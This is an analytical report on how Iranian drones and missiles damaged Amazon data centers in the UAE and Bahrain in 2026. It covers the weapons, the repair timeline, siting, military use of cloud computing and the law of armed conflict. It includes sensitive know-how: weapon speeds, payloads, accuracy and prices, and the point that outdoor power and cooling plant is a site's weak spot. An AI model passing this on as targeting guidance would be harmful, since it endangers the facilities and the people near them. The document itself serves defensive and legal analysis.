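# Protecting large data centers in the Gulf against drones and missiles after the 2026 strikes

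## Data centers, cloud regions and the weapons used against them

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. Banks, delivery companies and ministries rent time on these machines instead of running their own, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) fill whole campuses with them. On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck three data centers belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two were in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one was in Bahrain. They were probably the first data centers that any country had deliberately attacked from the air in a war, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). By August, Egypt Independent had counted at least five data centers in the Gulf region that Iran or the United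 States had attacked.

Since the 2026 strikes, governments, data center operators and cloud companies have discussed protecting data centers with safer sites, air defense, stronger buildings, underground construction, more backup power and cooling, several small sites instead of one big one, and copies of data in other countries. How much each measure can help depends on what is inside a data center, how cloud companies arrange their buildings, and which weapon is used.

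### From the grid to the server

Electricity reaches a data center from the public grid at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (banks of large circuit breakers) divides the supply among the buildings. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a set of batteries and electronics that takes over at once if the grid fails. The batteries usually last only minutes, which is long enough for diesel generators to start, and the generators can run as long as they have fuel. Cables carry the power to the racks, the tall metal frames that hold the servers.

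Data centers use large and growing amounts of electricity. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a rack of ordinary processors uses 5 to 15 kilowatts and a rack of AI chips uses more than 100. They write that a conventional data center can need 20 megawatts or more, about as much as 15,000 to 20,000 American homes.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which takes a separate industrial plant to remove. Air or liquid carries the heat from the server hall to chillers, which work like very large refrigerators. Fans or cooling towers then release it outside. Towers do this by evaporating water, and some of the larger sites consume up to 5 million gallons (19 million liters) a day. If the cooling stops, the servers may have to shut down within minutes, even if they still have power.

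Servers and batteries normally sit indoors. Transformers, generators and the equipment that releases heat usually stand in yards beside the building or on its roof, because they need outside air, produce exhaust or are too bulky to enclose. The walls therefore protect the data better than the equipment needed to keep it available. Kahn pointed out after the March strikes that damage to cooling units, generators or gas turbines can disable a site without a direct hit on the server halls.

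### Regions, zones and failover

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers worldwide and rent out computing. Their customers choose a region rather than a specific building. A region is a group of data centers in one area that the provider sells as a single location. It contains several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power and cooling, designed so that a failure in one zone does not spread to the others. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, puts at least three zones in every region.

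Cloud regions have several zones to allow failover, which means moving a service to another zone when its first one stops working. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Virtual Private Cloud* says customers can build applications and databases that fail over between zones automatically. Failover loses data unless the second zone already holds the latest copy. Many systems therefore use synchronous replication, in which the software confirms a payment, for example, only after both zones have recorded it.

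This limits the distance between zones. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip between zones 100 kilometers apart takes about one millisecond. At 1,000 kilometers it takes about ten milliseconds, and that delay applies to every confirmed change. AWS's technical documentation page *Availability Zones* gives a spacing of up to about 100 kilometers and lists the disasters that should not strike two zones at once: earthquakes, fires, tornadoes, floods, and failures of utility power, water or fiber connections.

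Distance between a region's zones does not protect them from air attack as it does from floods and tornadoes. A flood follows low ground and a tornado cuts a narrow track, but an attacker chooses the targets, and weapons that fly hundreds of kilometers can reach every zone in a region on the same morning. One barrage hit the two sites in the UAE.

### What security meant before the war

Data centers were protected against break-ins. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), John Bekisz, a vice president at the security consultancy Guidepost, described the usual measures: blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, cameras, fences and vehicle barriers. Operators had car bombs and smuggled explosives in mind, and Bekisz said missiles had "not been the top priority."

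In Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026), he explained that his clients worried most about insiders, people authorized to be in the building who might plug a USB stick into a server or damage the electrical plant. Outside, the designers guarded against ramming vehicles and truck bombs, partly by using shrubs, trees and earth banks to hide the building from the road. They relied on redundant equipment in case of breakdowns and on building standards to protect against storms and fire. Bisnow's *Iran's Data Center Drone Strikes Preview Peril Ahead For Big Tech* repeats a remark by Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, summing up the prevailing idea of protection as "guards and good cybersecurity."

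Much of this hardware works by creating standoff, the distance between an explosion and the thing being protected. Blast pressure falls steeply with distance, so a barrier that stops a truck bomb well short of the wall greatly reduces the pressure that reaches it, but the barrier offers no protection against a weapon that flies over it.

Operators left air attack out of their plans partly because they could do little about it. U.S. law forbids them to install anti-aircraft missiles. For drones, Bekisz advised installing detectors and calling the local emergency services. Air defense is a government responsibility, and most of the industry developed in countries where nobody expected an air raid. If a whole building was lost, the industry relied on another zone to take over its work.

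That reasoning was weaker in the Gulf, where infrastructure had been attacked before. According to *Iran's Evolving Missile and Drone Threat* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026), Iran attacked the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in September 2019 with seven cruise missiles and 18 drones, its first strike to combine the two weapons. Gulf states have long defended refineries and desalination plants. Jesse Marks, an analyst quoted by Jones, asked whether these states were extending that protection to data centers or treating them as "commercial real estate outside the security perimeter."

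In January 2026 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative on semiconductor supply chains and export controls that brought in the UAE and Qatar. It included nothing on defending the data centers that would house the chips, according to an article from the news site Rest of World, republished by Scroll.in. Sam Zabin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in the article that US officials and companies had put expansion ahead of "kinetic risk mitigation," meaning protection against physical attack.

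### Drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles

By the end of the war's second day, Iran had fired 541 drones, 165 ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles at the UAE, according to Emirati defense ministry figures reported in Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026). Drones made up about three quarters of the total.

A one-way attack drone is a cheap, slow, propeller-driven aircraft that carries a warhead and explodes on impact. Iran's main model, the Shahed-136, is about 3.5 meters long and takes off from a rail that fits on an ordinary truck. It flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch, using an inertial system to estimate its position from its own motion and satellite signals to correct the estimate (Reed 2026, *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone*). The basic version has no camera and cannot follow a moving target, but this hardly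 matters in an attack on a building.

The Shahed-136 cruises at about 185 kilometers an hour. At that speed, a 200-kilometer flight, a reasonable estimate for crossing the Gulf, takes about 65 minutes. Defenders may get less warning than that, because a small composite airframe flying low shows up poorly on radars designed for faster, higher targets. A jet-powered version, the Shahed-238, flies at 500 to 600 kilometers an hour and covers the same distance in 20 to 24 minutes. Reed compares the Shahed-136's explosive charge to several 155-millimeter artillery shells, enough to wreck or badly damage an electrical substation.

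A cruise missile is also a small pilotless aircraft, but it is faster and carries a heavier warhead. Jet-powered models of the kind Iran uses against land targets typically fly at 700 to 900 kilometers an hour, so the 200-kilometer crossing takes about a quarter of an hour. They fly low and can change course in flight. According to War on the Rocks' *Under the Radar, Iran's Cruise Missile Capabilities Advance*, many air defense systems do not cover all directions, so a missile may arrive from an unwatched side. Ruhe and Cicurel conclude that cruise missiles, though slower than ballistic ones, give less early warning, especially over water.

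A ballistic missile is a rocket whose engine burns for a short time, after which the missile coasts along a high arc and falls on its target at several times the speed of sound. The Iranian news agency ISNA has claimed a speed of more than 17,000 kilometers an hour for the Sejil, which has a range of 2,000 kilometers, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *What are Iran's ballistic missile capabilities* (2026). The shorter-range missiles that Iran can use across the Gulf do not need to go that fast, but a senior US military official quoted by Crisis Group still put the reaction time in the northern Gulf at "single digit minutes."

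Iran's short-range Fateh-110 missile reaches 200 to 300 kilometers, according to CSIS's *Fateh-110*. The Zolfaghar, also a short-range missile, reaches about 700 kilometers, and its warhead separates in flight and can adjust its course on the way down. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iran's Zolfaghar SRBM* (2026) lists its accuracy as 100 meters, meaning about half of the missiles should land within 100 meters of the aim point. That is accurate enough to hit a large campus, though poor for hitting a particular building.

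The prices in the table are much less certain than the speeds. The drone profile comes from CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*, and the missile prices come from Cicurel's *Burn Rate* (2025). The cruise missile price, from the website Broad Horizon, is a rough guide at best.

| Weapon | Warhead or payload | Estimated price | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 drone | 20–50 kg | $20,000–50,000 | CSIS |
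| Cruise missile | 200 kg (Paveh model) | $500,000–1.5 million (Hoveizeh model) | Ruhe and Cicurel; Broad Horizon |
| Fateh-110 ballistic missile | 500 kg | $2.1 million | CSIS; Cicurel |
| Zolfaghar ballistic missile | 450–600 kg | $150,000 | MDAA; Cicurel |

The Zolfaghar has more than twice the range of the Fateh-110, so it is hard to see why it would cost a fourteenth as much. Cicurel also lists two medium-range missiles, the Emad at $250,000 and the Ghadr at $5 million. Gaps that wide probably reflect poor information more than real differences in cost. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, used $1 million to $2 million for any Iranian ballistic missile in her estimates for Middle East Eye. At her prices, one missile costs as much as 20 to 100 Shaheds.

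The drone's cost estimate is also uncertain. Most public estimates rest on Russian-built versions, and none seems to come from a parts breakdown of an Iranian one, as Phenomenal World (2026) noted, so the true cost may be lower. Russia paid more, about $200,000 per drone in 2022 and $70,000 by 2025, according to Reed. Even at the Russian price, the drone is cheap enough to send in large numbers. The Zolfaghar ballistic missile arrives in a tenth of the time or less and carries roughly ten times as much explosive, so a wall that withstands a Shahed drone may not stop it.

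### Why the data centers were there

Gulf governments could offer AI companies land, cheap energy and a great deal of investment money at a time when data centers in the United States were straining the power grids, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* observed. They lacked the most advanced AI chips, which come from American companies and are subject to US export controls. In May 2025 President Trump toured the region and announced agreements that gave the Gulf access to them. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* put the allowance for one planned campus in Abu Dhabi at up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. The value of planned digital projects in the Gulf, mainly data centers, rose from about $20 billion at the end of April to about $80 billion in mid-May, according to MEED's *Gulf seizes AI opportunities* (2025).

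The UAE-US AI Campus was the largest of the planned projects. Led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners, it was designed for 5 gigawatts on 26 square kilometers, as much power as 250 conventional 20-megawatt data centers. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt computing cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in the third quarter of 2026 (Informa Connect, 2026). In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain planned 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Google had announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, Microsoft had committed $15.2 billion to the UAE, and Elon Musk's company xAI had announced a 500-megawatt Saudi site. All of these projects were still under construction when the strikes came, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. Far less capacity was already running. According to market figures cited by Informa Connect, the Gulf states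 had more than 110 data centers in January 2026, and the UAE led the region with just over 400 megawatts of colocation (space rented to other companies for their machines).

A few people had said that this was risky. Marks's *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* notes that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Chris Chivvis warned about the threat from drones in the Washington Post in July 2025. In November the Foreign Policy Research Institute called the neglect of data centers as defense assets "a strategic blind spot," though it was writing about the United States. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London who had studied infrastructure of worldwide importance, told Kahn that he had spoken with senior officials in many countries and found almost nobody examining such risks systematically. Specialists in Iranian missiles were also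 focused on other targets. When Ruhe and Cicurel wrote in February 2026 that Iran could strike the Gulf within minutes and from several directions, they were considering military bases, ports, shipping and energy plants.

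## What the 2026 strikes damaged

The fullest account of the damage comes from Amazon. AWS (2026) began posting notices on a public status page within an hour of the first strike, and monitoring websites kept timestamped copies. For almost five hours AWS mentioned only a power problem. It then wrote that "objects" had struck a data center, and it named drones only after nearly 36 hours, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out. On March 3 the company switched to private messages for affected customers. Its public page has no entry on the Gulf outages between then and April 30, so the evidence for those eight weeks comes from press statements, governments at war and unnamed sources.

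### The hour and the date

The first strike hit a data center in zone 2, one of AWS's three zones in the UAE. Accounts differ on the time. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, puts the strike before sunrise, while Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* puts it at 4:30 in the afternoon.

Amazon's notices show that the strike happened in the afternoon. They use US Pacific time, so "around 4:30 AM PST" is 4:30 pm in the UAE. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) shows the first notice at 12:51 UTC, or 4:51 pm in the UAE. Reading 4:30 am as local time would place the strike before dawn. According to a later notice, zone 2 lost power at about 4:00 am Pacific, half an hour before the impact that supposedly caused the outage, so neither time is exact.

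The date of the other two strikes is less certain. They may have happened on March 2, although many accounts put all three on March 1. At 9:41 p.m. on March 1, AWS reported that its other UAE zones were working normally. The first sign of trouble in zone 3 came at 9:59 the next morning, about 17 hours after the strike on zone 2. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) lists the Bahrain outage three minutes earlier, at 05:56 UTC.

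AWS's notices best fit a second wave of strikes on Monday morning that reached the UAE and Bahrain at about the same time. A Reuters report, carried as The News International's *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026), has the Sunday fire eventually leading the authorities to cut power to two clusters of data centers, which would fit everything into a single day. But AWS later said drones had "directly struck" two UAE facilities, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), and a data center is unlikely to run normally for 17 hours after a direct hit. AWS has not published the time of either of the later strikes.

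### From impact to shutdown

The impact in zone 2 caused sparks and a fire. The fire department shut off power to the building, including its generators, while crews fought the flames. Firefighters do this because water conducts electricity and a data center carries a lot of current. That left only the batteries, which last minutes, so even servers the explosion had not touched shut down.

Five hours after the strike, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. It expected to reconnect the zone within several hours, which makes sense only if its engineers believed most of the equipment still worked. The power cut therefore probably caused more of the first night's outage than the explosion did. More backup generators would not have helped, because the fire department would have switched them off too.

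In its first notice to mention drones, AWS listed structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, "in some cases," water damage from putting out fires, as Fortune (2026) reported. Water short-circuits live electronics and can corrode even unpowered circuit boards and connectors. AWS did not say which sites had which kinds of damage, and the only fire it has described individually is the one in zone 2.

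On March 2, AWS listed cooling among the systems that needed repair in both countries, but did not explain what had broken. A cooling failure cannot have kept the servers in zone 2 down that first evening, because they had no power and so produced no heat. However, crews had to repair the chillers or their power supply before they could restart the servers.

A drone came down close to the Bahrain data center, and the zone lost power even though nothing hit the data center directly. As in the UAE, AWS said the building, the cooling and the power systems needed repair. The likely reason is damage to outdoor equipment, though AWS has not identified what broke.

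Repairs started slowly everywhere because the company first had to coordinate with local authorities and make sure the buildings were safe to enter. It also warned that the war made conditions unpredictable. It planned to check the stored data before bringing the storage systems back. Software engineers made faster progress because they could work from elsewhere. By March 3, customers in the UAE could save and retrieve new files, but full access to older files depended on repairing the buildings.

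Drones struck a building in both zone 2 and zone 3, but AWS's September notices show that it had given up on the data held only in zone 2 while still trying to recover systems in zone 3. According to the public record, zone 2 also had a fire, followed by a forced power cut and possibly a soaking. Fire and water may have destroyed more storage equipment than the explosion did, but the two buildings could also have taken very different hits, and AWS has not said what caused the lasting damage.

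### Bahrain in late March and April

On the night of March 23, Amazon announced another disruption in Bahrain. The company blamed drone activity in the area and asked customers to keep moving their workloads elsewhere, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) adds that Amazon did not confirm direct damage to its buildings. The physical cause of the outage is therefore not established. A drone might have damaged the site or cut a power line serving it, or the operators might have shut equipment down as a precaution.

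The evidence for a strike on April 1 is stronger. Bahrain's interior ministry announced that civil defense teams were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but it did not name the company or describe the damage. The Financial Times then reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). The next day Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that runs most of the country's missile program, said it had destroyed Amazon's center in Bahrain.

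In a notice on September 15, more than five months later, AWS confirmed that a second Bahrain zone had failed in April and that this had made the whole region unavailable. It also referred to damage in more than one zone. The notice doesn't give the day or the weapon, but the month matches, and no one has reported another April strike on Amazon in Bahrain. Together with the ministry's statement, the notice makes the April 1 strike close to certain, though only the IRGC has used the word "destroyed".

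### The Oracle building in Dubai

The IRGC made a second claim on April 2, saying it had hit a data center in Dubai belonging to the American software company Oracle. The Dubai government's media office called this false the next day, according to The Star's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026). On April 4 the office confirmed a minor incident in Dubai Internet City, a business district, where falling debris from an interception had hit the front of Oracle's building. It reported no injuries, according to The Tribune's *UAE: Debris from aerial interception hits building in Dubai Internet City*.

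The two statements from Dubai can both be true, since debris on a facade is not a strike on a data center. But the sequence, which W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* also sets out, is a reason to treat official denials with caution. Another is that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities had repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes, as the German broadcaster DW reported. The IRGC had an equally clear interest in exaggerating them. Both sides' accounts support limited damage to the outside of an Oracle building. No independent evidence has emerged that any Oracle data center stopped working.

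### After the April 8 ceasefire

A ceasefire took effect on April 8, but some attacks continued, so data centers could still be hit. The UAE's count of Iranian missiles and drones it had shot down rose by 26 between April 9 and May 10, although some of those may have been shot down before the ceasefire and counted late.

Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish* states that an Iranian drone damaged Amazon's Middle East data centers in early May, but nothing in Amazon's notices supports this. The claim may come from a misreading of AWS's April 30 updates, which described war damage in both countries without dating it. Someone reading them in early May could easily have thought the damage was new.

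AWS's September notices don't mention any later attack either, and the Bahrain notice refers only to damage in March and April. This is good evidence that there was no later damage in Bahrain, since AWS was explaining why it had lost the region. The evidence is weaker for the UAE. On March 3 AWS described zone 1 as working normally, apart from services that depended on the damaged zones, but in September it listed zone 1 among the "affected" zones where it was still recovering systems. Those dependencies could account for the change, and AWS has reported no strike on zone 1, but it has not explained the new wording. Its notices also cover only its own buildings. Egypt Independent's August count of at least five was broader because it also included American attacks.

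### Repairs

Amazon's estimate of the repair time grew with almost every inspection.

| Notice from AWS | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Evening of March 1 | Several hours | No outage yet |
| March 2 | At least a day | At least a day |
| Early March 3, Gulf time | "Prolonged" | "Prolonged" |
| April 30 | Several months | Several months |
| September 15 | No date; update due "in the coming months" | No date; update due in early 2027 |

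By April 30, AWS described its Bahrain region as unavailable. The UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, though some of their work still ran normally. Customers who relied on third-party monitors could have missed this. One such monitor, Pingoru, marked the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, nine days before Amazon announced that repairs there would take months.

In September the company stopped trying to recover what it held only in Bahrain or only in zone 2 of the UAE, so customers without another copy lost it permanently. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) described this more broadly than Amazon had. The UAE notice concerns access to the data and systems in one zone, and AWS did not rule out reopening the region. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and remained committed to customers in both countries.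 *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) also reported this statement.

Replacement is a larger job than repair because the company has to obtain new servers, and the electrical and cooling equipment to run them, instead of drying out and testing the old ones. Amazon says this work is under way in the UAE. For Bahrain, it has said only that it will give more information in early 2027. As of mid-November, AWS had posted no Gulf updates since its September notices and still listed both outages as open. It had not published a reopening date, a cost or a description of how any new buildings would differ from the old ones.

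### Whether Iran aimed at the data centers

Whether the March strikes were deliberate affects how data centers should be protected. If they were stray shots, moving data centers away from military bases and other obvious targets might be enough, but if Iran targeted the data centers, it can do so again anywhere within range. Kahn treated the strikes as deliberate. Reuters, as repeated by The Nation Thailand, more cautiously described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center, which would be true even if the strike was an accident.

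RUSI judged it "highly likely" that Iran had deliberately targeted the UAE sites. It argued that Iran had been hitting targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and that its drones could easily hit something as large as a data center. It also pointed to a list of "legitimate targets" that the Iranian news agency Tasnim published after the attack, which included the offices and infrastructure of AWS and other American technology companies. The IRGC claimed responsibility for the strikes, saying it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas.

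Precision shows that Iran could have hit the buildings on purpose, but not that it did. The list and the claim both came afterward, when Iran had a reason to present a lucky hit as planned. The pattern of damage is more persuasive. Shaheds fly to preset coordinates, and drones directly struck two separate Amazon facilities. Jamming or a partly successful interception could send one drone into a data center by chance, but two such accidents at the same company's buildings would be very unlikely. The UAE strikes were very probably deliberate, although no one has published the drones' programmed targets.

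The evidence that the first Bahrain strike was aimed at the data center is weaker. The Iranian news agency Fars said Iran targeted the site for its supposed support of enemy military and intelligence work. But the drone landed near the building, and it might have been aimed at something else or thrown off course by the defenses. The timing suggests the strike was planned, since the Bahrain zone and zone 3 in the UAE failed within minutes of each other. No public evidence indicates what the drones were aimed at in the March 23 disruption.

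The April 1 strike on the Bahrain site is the clearest case because the IRGC had warned on March 31 that it would target American technology firms in the region. The site burned the day after the warning, and on April 2 the IRGC claimed the attack and referred to its warning, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Around the same time, according to W.Media, the IRGC released a video with a satellite image of the unfinished Stargate UAE site.

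In its April statement, the IRGC called the Bahrain attack its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, The Star reported. Read literally, that would mean the March strikes were aimed at something else, which fits poorly with the March claims. But the statement also presented the attack as revenge for assassinations, so "first" may refer only to that new campaign. The wording slightly weakens the March judgment, but the two direct hits are stronger evidence.

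The Oracle incident is harder to classify. The IRGC announced that it had meant to hit the company, but no one has established where the intercepted weapon was heading, and the place where its debris fell does not reveal its target.

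## Choosing sites and separating military from civilian computing

If Iran targeted Amazon's buildings on purpose, governments and companies can help protect future data centers by choosing sites and limiting what runs inside to make them harder to reach or less worth attacking. No Gulf government appears to have published rules on siting data centers with air attack in mind, and most of what is known about their plans comes from unnamed sources.

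### Distance and warning time

Each extra 100 kilometers between launch point and target adds about half an hour to a Shahed-136's flight but only about a minute to a ballistic missile's. Greater distance therefore gives defenders more time mainly against slow drones, the weapon that damaged the Amazon sites, and only if someone detects the drones early in the flight.

After a warning, staff can take shelter within minutes, and operators can move running services to another site if they have prepared one. But operators cannot copy the stored data elsewhere in time. Copying one petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes about 22 hours, and a large data center may hold many petabytes.

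Greater distance also puts a site out of range of some missiles, but small Gulf states have little room to use this. Bahrain is only about 50 kilometers long, and all of the UAE is within about 450 kilometers of the Iranian coast, easily in range of Iran's Zolfaghar missile.

Saudi Arabia can build data centers farther from Iran, since its Red Sea coast is over 1,000 kilometers away, but the southern end of that coast is next to Yemen. The Houthis, an armed Yemeni movement backed by Iran, claimed two strikes on Riyadh's international airport in October 2026, the first of which killed 12 people, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Riyadh is about 600 kilometers from Iran and roughly 900 from Houthi territory, so Saudi planners have to consider a site's distance from both.

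### Military bases and other targets nearby

A data center close to a military base can be damaged by weapons meant for the base. Given the Zolfaghar's listed accuracy, a few kilometers of separation removes most of the danger from missiles that work properly. Drones are less predictable because jamming can send them off course. Interceptions also scatter debris, as happened at the Oracle building in Dubai.

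A base's air defenses may not protect its neighbors. The United States reportedly let some projectiles pass when they did not threaten American forces, according to ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict.

Iran also attacked many places other than bases. ACLED's account of the attacks on the UAE includes a port, an airport, a gas complex and several industrial and economic zones. Moffet and Travers (2026) point out in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that most data centers stand in thinly populated industrial zones because they need space, power and water. Iran attacked places like these in the UAE. A more isolated site would need its own power lines and fiber connections, and no one has published an estimate of how much these would add to the cost of a Gulf project.

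### Stargate UAE and the limits of secrecy

Stargate UAE shows how hard it is to change a data center's location after construction starts. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran targeted it during the war. The location was not publicly known, according to the Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

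The Iranian video that threatened the complex in April still included a map that purported to show its location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." A campus this large was unlikely to stay secret, because commercial satellites can photograph the site before the buildings go up. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes data centers as often the size of small cities and difficult to hide.

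Construction of the $30 billion first phase began in 2025, so moving it would mean writing off work already done. Reuters' sources expect it to stay at its current site, with changes to protect it from air attack. They expect the rest of the campus will probably be split among several other sites. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review.

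Companies can more easily hide what a building is used for. The Intercept (2026) noted that Amazon does not publish the locations of the cloud regions it reserves for the Pentagon. This secrecy can protect a military site, but it also makes it harder to show that a commercial site has no military role.

### Iran's changing reasons

Iran at first justified the March strikes by claiming that the sites had a military role. Fars described the Bahrain attack as an attempt "to identify" that role, Kahn reported. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. OODA Loop's *Iran hits Amazon data centres in jolt to Gulf AI drive* reports that Fars also said Iran had targeted Microsoft. But according to Briefly's *Microsoft hints at bit bunkers for war zones*, no weapon had struck a Microsoft data center by the time the company's president, Brad Smith, discussed the attacks.

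In its March 31 warning, the IRGC named 18 companies: Cisco, HP, Intel, Oracle, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Nvidia, JPMorgan, Tesla, GE, Boeing, G42 and Spire Solutions, a cybersecurity firm in Dubai. It accused American technology companies of helping to select and track assassination targets. It said it would destroy one company facility for every assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* adds that the IRGC told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometer to evacuate.

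Amazon was not on the list of threatened companies, although its Bahrain site burned the next day. The threat is therefore weaker evidence of a specific plan against Amazon than the IRGC's later claim of responsibility. The list also fits poorly with a campaign against military computing, because it included JPMorgan, a bank, and Tesla, which is best known for cars, as well as the major defense suppliers Boeing and Palantir.

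By the autumn Iran was openly describing data centers as economic targets. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, threatened cables, data centers and AI facilities if heavy fighting resumed. In late November he told CNN that Iran would target the data centers American companies were building in the region if President Trump restarted the war. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he said, predicting a crisis worse than that of 1929, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026).

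*Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that Rezaei gave no evidence for that prediction. It also cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the United States will have about half of the world's data center market by 2030, so a Gulf attack is unlikely to cause an American depression. The threat to the buildings themselves is more believable, given what Iran did in March and April.

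### Which military work runs where

The US military relies on commercial clouds. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle hold contracts under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), the Pentagon's program for buying cloud computing. According to Kahn, several news organizations have also reported that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran. Claude runs on Amazon's cloud. None of this establishes that the work took place in the Gulf.

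| Computing | Where it runs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Pentagon-only regions | Iowa and Virginia | The Intercept |
| Oracle's Pentagon-only facilities | Illinois, Arizona and Virginia | The Intercept |
| Amazon's Pentagon-only regions | Not public | The Intercept |
| Claude for US intelligence work | Amazon's cloud, sites not public | Kahn |
| US military work in Amazon's Gulf regions | No public evidence of any | UNIDIR |

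Pentagon rules give some reason to doubt that the Gulf sites held American military data. They require the Pentagon's cloud contractors to keep data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an authorized official approves an exception. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write that they know of no such exception for the Gulf. Klonowska and Schmitt think that if American forces did use the sites, it was more likely for running AI than for storage, because a nearby data center responds faster.

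Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* argues the opposite, that Amazon's Gulf facilities hosted US intelligence applications. It cites as evidence that American forces used Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud. But Amazon's cloud has data centers in many countries, so this does not show that the Gulf facilities hosted those applications.

Klonowska and Schmitt argue that Iran's bombardment started an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain themselves, so Emirati or Bahraini military data, as well as US military data, could make a building a target. It is not publicly known whether the Amazon sites held any Emirati or Bahraini military data.

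### The legal test

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian objects, which no one may attack, and military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

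Whether a data center is a lawful target depends mainly on its "use," meaning what it does now, and its "purpose," meaning what its users intend for it later. The building itself has to serve the military, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target. A building also doesn't qualify just because a company once trained a model there that soldiers now use. Moffet and Travers think a data center could qualify because of its location if it is enclosed within a secure military area, but a site merely near a base, like Stargate UAE, is a different case.

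An attacker who is unsure whether the building is a military target must presume that it is civilian. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore object to Fars's wording, because a military must identify a target's role before attacking and cannot bomb a building to find out. Rezaei's economic argument also fails on an ordinary reading of Article 52(2), because a fall in American share prices is not a military advantage.

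Even a strike on a military objective can be illegal. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm, for example by using a more precise weapon.

### When military work is a small share

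Suppose that 5 percent of the servers in a building analyze intelligence for an army at war with Iran, while the rest work for banks, hospitals and delivery companies. The whole building can become a military objective under what León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague called "the dominant legal view" in an interview with The Intercept. The military servers only have to make an effective contribution, a threshold that Klonowska and Schmitt consider fairly low.

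The main disagreement is over proportionality. The United States and Israel treat a data center with both military and civilian servers as a single target. They give no weight to the civilian servers, although they still count harm to people and to neighboring property. Under their approach, a night attack on an isolated, nearly empty data center would probably be lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must also count the civilian parts of the building. Whether that attack was lawful would then depend on how valuable the military work was and how much civilian equipment the attack would destroy.

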